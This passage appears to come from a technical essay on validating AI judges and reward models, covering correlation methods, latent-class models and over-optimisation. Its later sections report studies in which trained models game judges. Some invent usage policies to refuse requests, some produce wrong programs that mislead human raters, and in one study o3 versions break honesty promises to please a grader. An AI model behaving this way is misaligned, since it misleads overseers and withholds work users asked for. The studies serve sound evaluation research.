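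The next matrix uses invented figures for an AI judge, a human and two objective measures. The accuracy measure is the share of an answer's claims that a fact-checker can confirm from documents. The clarity measure is how well new readers do on a comprehension test. In this example, the judge and the human respond to quality and length as in World A, accuracy and clarity are unrelated, and each objective measure correlates at 0.7 with the quality it measures.

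| | Judge, accuracy | Judge, clarity | Human, accuracy | Human, clarity | Objective, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, clarity | 0.36 | | | | |
| Human, accuracy | **0.66** | 0.30 | | | |
| Human, clarity | 0.30 | **0.66** | 0.25 | | |
| Objective, accuracy | **0.42** | 0.00 | **0.42** | 0.00 | |
| Objective, clarity | 0.00 | **0.42** | 0.00 | **0.42** | 0.00 |

The bold figures compare two methods of measuring the same quality. The judge and the human meet the first three conditions, since 0.66 is higher than 0.30, 0.36 and 0.25. The fourth condition can't be checked because two qualities are too few to form a pattern. Even though the first three conditions are met, 45 percent of the agreement between the judge and the human on each quality comes from length.

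The judge's accuracy scores correlate at 0.30 with the human's clarity scores, but the objective measures show no relationship between accuracy and clarity, so something other than quality must influence both sets of scores. Subtracting 0.30 from the judge and human's agreement of 0.66 leaves 0.36, the part that comes from quality.

Without the objective measures, the 0.30 could mean that accurate answers also tend to be clear. Sunkavalli gives a similar warning about essays. Trained human raters' scores for different traits of the same essay had raw correlations of 0.54 to 0.74, but these correlations alone aren't evidence of a halo effect, because good writers often do well on several traits.

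Subtraction also works only if the shared cue affects both qualities equally. A confident tone might raise scores for accuracy but not for clarity. The judge's accuracy scores would then be unrelated to people's clarity scores, and the whole effect of tone would appear in the matrix as agreement about accuracy. Campbell and Fiske thought researchers could usually hope to show only "relative validity", meaning two measures of a trait share more than their methods alone would produce.

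Recent studies of LLMs have used parts of this approach:

- *EviDial* (2026) examined five protocols for deciding whether nine symptoms of depression were assessable. Correlations averaged 0.738 for the same symptom across protocols and 0.309 for different symptoms within a protocol. The paper warns that these figures do not independently confirm validity. The gap also varied by language, with 0.84 and 0.51 in Chinese but 0.55 and 0.05 in English.
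- In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), people's ratings of accuracy and nuance correlated most strongly with the judge's score for coherence, at 0.63 and 0.67. If the judge's score for correctness measured what people meant by accuracy, it should have been the closest match. But the study compared only five models, so chance could easily explain this.
- *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had LLMs from seven providers score 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 qualities. The paper treats agreement among the LLMs as evidence of convergent validity, but LLMs that read the same transcript are similar methods. Its comparisons with traditional measures that don't use an LLM are a better test.

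Statisticians have also built factor models that estimate how much of each score comes from the trait and how much from the method. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the version closest to Campbell and Fiske's idea often fails to produce a usable solution, even with simulated data designed to fit it. Simpler versions are more stable but restrict how the methods can be related, for example by assuming that they are uncorrelated. That assumption rules out the correlation that a cue shared by a judge and a human would create.

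Marsh and colleagues measure each combination of trait and method with several questions, correct the correlations for random error, and test Campbell and Fiske's conditions statistically. This makes the comparisons more precise but doesn't remove the effect of a cue that influences every question in the same way.

### Two outside measures

Researchers can estimate a judge's validity without human labels if they have two other measures of the target quality that don't share the judge's errors. These measures can be weak. For a customer support chatbot, they might be whether the customer's problem came back within a week and whether an engineer who examined the account found the recommended fix correct.

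Call the two measures V₁ and V₂. If quality is the only thing that they and the judge have in common, each correlation is the product of two validities. Multiplying the judge's correlations with V₁ and V₂, then dividing by the correlation between V₁ and V₂, cancels the validities of the outside measures:

judge's validity² = r(J,V₁) × r(J,V₂) / r(V₁,V₂)

The table applies the formula to Worlds A and B, with outside measures that each correlate at 0.7 with quality.

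| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's correlation with V₁ or V₂ | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Correlation between V₁ and V₂ | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Estimated validity of the judge | 0.60 | 0.845 |
| Estimate if a human label replaces V₂ | 0.81 | 0.845 |
| True validity of the judge | 0.60 | 0.845 |

The formula recovers the right answer in both worlds, although each outside measure accounts for only about half of the variation in quality. The fourth row uses an ordinary human label as one of the measures. In World A, the human shares the judge's preference for length, so the estimate rises to 0.81. The human label is more accurate than the outside measures, but it is less useful here because, unlike them, it shares errors with the judge.

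Weak measures require more data. With 200 answers, the margin of error would be about 0.13 in World A and 0.09 in World B, which is small enough to tell these two worlds apart but too large to distinguish judges of similar quality.

Nutrition researchers call this formula the method of triads and use it to check questionnaires about what people usually eat. They compare the questionnaire with an interview about the past day's food and with a biomarker, such as the level of a vitamin in the blood. *Use of the Method of Triads* explains that biomarkers are useful because their random errors are independent of those in people's reports.

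*Relative Validity and Reproducibility of a Semi-quantitative Food Frequency Questionnaire* reports that, for folate, a B vitamin, the questionnaire correlated at 0.49 with the interviews and 0.45 with the blood test, and the interviews correlated at 0.48 with the blood test. The formula gives √(0.49 × 0.45 / 0.48), or 0.68. The researchers treat this as an upper limit and the questionnaire's correlation of 0.45 with the blood test as a lower limit. This is prudent because someone who forgets snacks on the questionnaire may also forget them in the interview. In World A, with a human label in place of the interview, the corresponding limits would be 0.42 and 0.81.

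Validity cannot exceed 1, so an estimate above 1 shows that chance or shared error has distorted the correlations. In *Validation of a Semi-Quantitative Food-Frequency Questionnaire for Dutch Pregnant Women*, the formula gave 1.10 for vitamin B12, which the researchers set to 1. In Contreras's data, the 25 models also described their own behaviour in a questionnaire, and their descriptions of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Using these descriptions and the human ratings as the outside measures gives the judges an even higher validity estimate of √(0.53 × 0.59 / 0.18), or 1.32.

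One explanation is that the judges and the models' self-descriptions share something that the human ratings lack. Contreras suggests this based on an equivalent test, but could not rule out chance with 25 models.

The outside measures can also share errors with each other. If this raised their correlation in World A from 0.49 to 0.59, the estimate would fall to 0.55, and the judge would look worse than it is. The formula also can't be used to identify what the measures have in common. If both outside measures measure correctness, the formula estimates how well the judge detects correctness, even if the researchers wanted to measure helpfulness.

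### Latent-class models for pass/fail labels

Statisticians use latent-class models for pass/fail labels. In these models, each answer belongs to one of two hidden classes, good or bad. Statisticians estimate the share of good answers and the raters' error rates that best explain the pattern of passes and fails. The simplest version assumes that raters err independently within each class.

Even then, researchers need at least three raters. Two raters can produce four patterns of passes and fails, but the shares of the patterns must add up to 1, so only three are independent. There are five unknowns: the share of good answers and each rater's sensitivity and specificity. With three raters, there are seven independent shares and seven unknowns.

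Allowing for shared errors adds two unknowns for each pair of raters, one for good answers and one for bad ones. With four raters and every pair related, there are 21 unknowns, but the data supply only 15 independent numbers to estimate them from. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) explain in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* that this is too little information for a unique estimate. Researchers therefore have to restrict which raters can share errors. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends choosing these restrictions in advance, ideally, from knowledge of how the tests work.

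*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (2023) tested the consequences of a wrong restriction. The researchers simulated 500 patients who each took five tests. Four were similar blood tests that could share errors, and the fifth was a laboratory culture with separate errors. They then analysed the results under different assumptions:

- Treating the culture as perfect made the blood tests' specificity look 10 to 20 percentage points too low, and none of the 95 percent intervals for it contained the true value.
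- Assuming independent errors was much better. But when the blood tests shared errors among infected patients, about 80 percent of the intervals for their sensitivity contained the true value, instead of 95 percent.
- Allowing for shared errors cost little precision even when there were none, so the researchers recommend doing it by default.

A similar study of AI might combine four LLM judges that read a program with a fifth check that runs it and so doesn't share their errors. If every rater only reads the program, the two classes that best explain their verdicts might be long and short programs rather than correct and incorrect ones.

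Other latent variable models have had this problem. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the general abilities that standard factor models extract from LLMs' benchmark scores are often proxies for the LLMs' size.

Asking one judge the same question repeatedly doesn't separate shared cues from validity either. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) offers a latent-class model for repeated verdicts, which requires the judge to accept good answers more often than bad ones. The smallest LLM in its tests met this condition even though it accepted 79 percent of the bad answers. A majority vote over that LLM's verdicts would therefore pass most bad answers, while the latent-class model could in principle correct for these errors. But if a judge always favours long answers, it will favour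 them in every repetition.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that, without any restriction on shared errors, LLM verdicts are compatible with any proportion of good answers from 0 to 100 percent, however many verdicts are collected. This is because the LLMs could produce the same pattern of verdicts for good answers as for bad ones, and the verdicts would then contain no information about quality. Assuming that good answers get at least as many passes as bad ones doesn't help, because identical patterns satisfy that assumption too.

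Outside evidence about the judge's error rates restores some information. If the judge passes a share w of the answers, has a sensitivity of at least a and a specificity of at least b, the share of good answers must lie between

(w + b − 1) / b and w / a

with limits of 0 and 1. For a judge that passes 62 percent of answers and has a sensitivity and specificity of at least 80 percent, the range is 52.5 to 77.5 percent. Chen and colleagues could narrow such ranges by recording which LLMs agreed, not just how many. In a test on toxic comments with three LLMs, this roughly halved the width. As with Rogan and Gladen's correction, error rates taken from labels that share the judge's errors could make the whole range wrong.

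### What each method can identify

| Method | Extra information needed | What it can identify | What it cannot identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens model equation | Measured cues for each answer | How much agreement runs through those cues | Whether the cues are signs of quality, or whether the rest comes from unmeasured cues |
| Partial correlation | The same | Agreement that remains after removing what the cues predict | Validity, if the cues are related to quality, incomplete or poorly measured |
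| Multitrait-multimethod matrix | Ratings of at least two qualities, ideally with objective measures | A shared cue that affects several qualities | A shared cue that affects only one quality |
| Two outside measures | Two measures whose errors are separate from the judge's and from each other | The judge's correlation with whatever the measures have in common | Whether that common factor is the target quality |
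| Latent-class model | At least three raters, and more if some share errors | Error rates, if the assumptions about shared errors are right | Error rates when any raters may share errors in any way |

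## What happens when the evaluator's scores are put to use

Several of the statistical methods need outside measures that don't share the evaluator's errors, and the later consequences of the outputs can provide them. Employers check a hiring test by seeing how well recruits later do the job, which psychologists call predictive validation. Developers can check an AI evaluator the same way. They score outputs, hide the scores from everyone who will handle the outputs or record the consequences, and later compare the scores with the consequences.

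### Sealed scores and later outcomes

Suppose a judge scores 1,000 changes that an AI system has proposed to a company's software, and the maintainers never see the scores. Six months later, someone else who hasn't seen the scores records which changes caused a fault. This is AT&T's sealed design with a better criterion, because a fault such as a crash doesn't depend on anyone's opinion the way a promotion does.

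The delay is a serious drawback, since the company may have replaced both the judge and the AI system by then. Faults also have many causes, and a sound change may fail because another team later edited the code around it. If such accidents are unrelated to the scores, they only add noise. But opportunity bias is also possible. If tidy-looking changes tend to go into less demanding parts of the program, a judge that gives tidy code higher scores will look better than it is.

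Companies also seldom release every change. Suppose World A's judge has a correlation of 0.42 with the outcome, and the company releases only the half of the changes that the judge scored higher. Among the released changes, the correlation would be about 0.27, because their scores cover a narrower range (range restriction). The company can avoid this by releasing a small random share of changes regardless of score, in cases where mistakes would do little harm.

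### How using a score changes the outputs

Sealed scores show how well a judge predicts human labels on ordinary outputs. Developers usually want to use the scores, either to keep the highest-scoring of several generated answers (best-of-n selection) or for reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Both methods favour whatever raises the score, including shared cues.

The next table shows the average gain, in standard deviations, from keeping whichever of 16 answers the judge scores highest, assuming that everything in Worlds A and B follows a normal distribution.

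| Average gain | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Score from a new human rater | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| True quality | 1.06 | 1.49 |
| Length | 1.06 | 0 |

New human labels are equally encouraging in both worlds, although quality improves much less in World A.

Quality can even fall if a model can strengthen the cue by making its answers worse. Suppose a model starts padding its answers, which makes them one standard deviation longer and half a standard deviation worse. In World A, the judge's score rises by 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and the human's by 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Training therefore encourages the padding, and people also rate the padded answers higher.

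Rechecking the judge's agreement with people may not reveal the problem. If the new sample mixes answers from before and after training, length will vary more than it used to. The table shows what happens in World A when the spread of length grows and the spread of quality stays the same.

| Standard deviation of length | Judge–human correlation | Judge's validity | Human's validity |
|---|---|---|---|
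| 1 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

In the second row, for example, length has a variance of 4, so the correlation is (0.36 + 0.30 × 4) / √(2.08 × 1.75), or 0.82. Agreement rises even though validity falls. If training instead made every answer equally long, agreement would fall but the judge's validity would rise to 0.75. The judge would then rank those answers more accurately than before, even if padding had made them all worse.

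Training can also spread a feature that the evaluator doesn't reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation in which the reward depended only on quality, but a second trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when it was negatively correlated. Length often changes in real training too. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a model trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its scores by writing longer outputs, while output length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

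### Over-optimisation

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as a regime in which raising the evaluator's score lowers true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimisation systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then used the smaller models' scores to select answers or train a model, and tracked the gold model's scores for the results.

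The gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n selection, it followed the formula

gold score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far selection has moved the outputs from the original model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers, and is back at its starting level by d = 4. The best of 16 already achieves 90 percent of the peak. Gao and colleagues devised the formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it still held when they tested it with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula has log d in place of the second d. Larger reward models and more training data both led to better gold scores.

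Over-optimisation can happen even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a similar formula fits methods that train directly on preferences. It also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation.

In the 2022 experiment, the gold model represents both the human labeller and the target quality, so its labels are correct by definition. The experiment shows what happens when a reward model's scores diverge from its labeller's. But if the labeller shares the reward model's error, new labels may keep showing improvement after quality has begun to fall.

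Checking answers against an answer key can detect this. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on primary-school maths problems, using verdicts from LLM judges that saw no reference answer. The table shows results for the smaller model (0.5 billion parameters) on 200 new problems, before and after 150 training steps.

| Source of the reward | Answers the judge accepts | Correct answers |
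|---|---|---|
| OLMo judge, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen judge, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen judge, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen judge, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Answer key | | 33% → 32% |

This model's performance collapsed with the weaker judges but not with the answer key, so the collapse is evidence against those judges. The flat result with the largest judge isn't evidence against that judge, because the answer key didn't clearly help this model either. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved by about five points with the answer key but showed no clear gain with any judge. The largest judge accepted one solution in which every step was right except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31.

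Ordinary validation did give some warning. Judges that better separated right from wrong answers before training tended to accept fewer new errors afterwards, with a rank correlation of −0.69 over 12 pairings of judge and model. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) also tested predictions of an evaluator's weaknesses, recording before training began which judge errors training was expected to exploit.

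### When people accept the wrong answers too

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model against an evaluator also misleads people. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own tests.

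For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two easiest of the benchmark's tests. This evaluator's scores correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, and people's verdicts correlated with one another at 0.63, so by the usual standard the evaluator was nearly as good as another human. Actual correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers that people accepted |
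|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained on ratings for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only items the model got wrong both before and after training, so its figures don't reflect a change in which items were wrong. In the second row, people's overall error rate rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent, which is worse than guessing between the two options.

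After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas before training they typically failed the first. The later programs were also harder to read. Evaluators spent slightly longer on them, so carelessness doesn't explain the extra mistakes. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. People with more time might have caught more errors, but developers often rely on quicker ratings than these.

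A second AI judge may be no better as a check. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained other models on the small judges' scores. When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the trained models also earned high scores from the larger judge. They earned these scores by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and adding a note that the refusal was appropriate. The same strategy worked on GPT-4.1, which preferred one such model to Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90 percent of creative writing comparisons. Human labels would probably have helped here, since someone who asked for a story would notice that the model hadn't written it.

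### Does benchmark accuracy predict the result of training?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark, meaning how often it picks the answer labelled as better. The benchmark can itself be validated against the results developers get when they use the reward model.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B. They put the trained copies on Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 blind votes. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the original model, though within the margin of error. The best benchmark measures, based on accuracy in predicting earlier Chatbot Arena votes, had a correlation of about 0.77 with the final ranking. With nine models, the 95 percent interval for that correlation runs from about 0.22 to 0.95, and testing many measures on the same nine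 models makes a high correlation more likely by chance.

The outcome in this experiment came later, but it was still a human opinion of a text. If voters like a certain style, a reward model that scores that style highly will predict the earlier votes and also produce a model that wins the later ones. Frick and colleagues found a sign of this when they adjusted the final votes for style. The correlations with preference-based measures fell slightly, while those with measures based on correct answers did not change.

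*RewardBench 2* mostly used outcomes with checkable answers, such as maths and programming tests. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with performance when each reward model chose the best of 16 answers. In a test of 17 reward models used for reinforcement learning, the score tracked results only roughly. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar results, unless they came from a different family than the model in training or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. In those cases, even high-scoring reward models often failed to help. Another likely reason the score was less predictive for reinforcement learning is that best-of-16 selection chooses among answers the model would have given anyway, while training can produce answers unlike any in the benchmark.

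However, best-of-n results can be hard to predict. *Personalized RewardBench* reports rank correlations of only 0.26 with best-of-n selection and 0.37 with reinforcement learning, and the two benchmarks it was compared with did worse.

Two evaluators can also reach the same accuracy for different reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which write an explanation before choosing an answer. Their accuracy on three benchmarks differed by less than one point. A model trained with Qwen3-14B's verdicts kept improving, but one trained with RRM-32B's verdicts deteriorated sharply even though the reward it received kept rising.

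An evaluator can choose the better response for an unsound reason. In one example, an evaluator correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but only because the reply contains a bulleted list. On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave an unsound reason for 59 percent of its correct choices, compared with 40 percent for Qwen3-14B. Across all the evaluators tested, accuracy correlated at 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained model's performance, while a score that required both the right choice and a sound reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. These figures come from only about seven evaluators, and Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and graded the explanations against them. An evaluator's stated reason may also not be its real one, but the result suggests that checking reasons can reveal when an evaluator relies on a cue like the bulleted list, which measuring accuracy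 alone would not show.

Some errors also matter much less than others. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that misjudging an output hardly affects training if the model being trained almost never produces that output. Underrating a mediocre answer can even help, because it keeps the model from getting stuck producing it. In their experiments with 13 reward models and four language models, the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in output quality was below 0.4, and sometimes negative. A separate reward model measured quality, so any errors it shared with the 13 could have distorted these correlations.

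### Models that learn what the grader rewards

The trained models described so far could have learned rewarded habits without representing the evaluator. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader wants, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

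They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. They then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
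|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader much more closely than the earlier version did, including when this meant being honest against the leadership's supposed wishes. Before seeing any documents, the two versions had broken the promise about equally often, so most of the gap comes from learning that the grader rewards honesty. Tests with harmless choices of coding style showed a similar trend. Over the training run, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users or leadership, while their choices between other authorities changed little.

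Such a model behaves well whenever it expects the grader to reward good behaviour, so high scores can't distinguish it from a model that would behave well anyway. Later outcomes can reveal the difference, but only if the model doesn't expect them to be graded. The evidence is limited to programming tasks and versions of o3 without safety training, and Højmark and colleagues could not rule out that some feature of the documents favoured the grader. Their method did correctly identify whom three other models had been trained to please.
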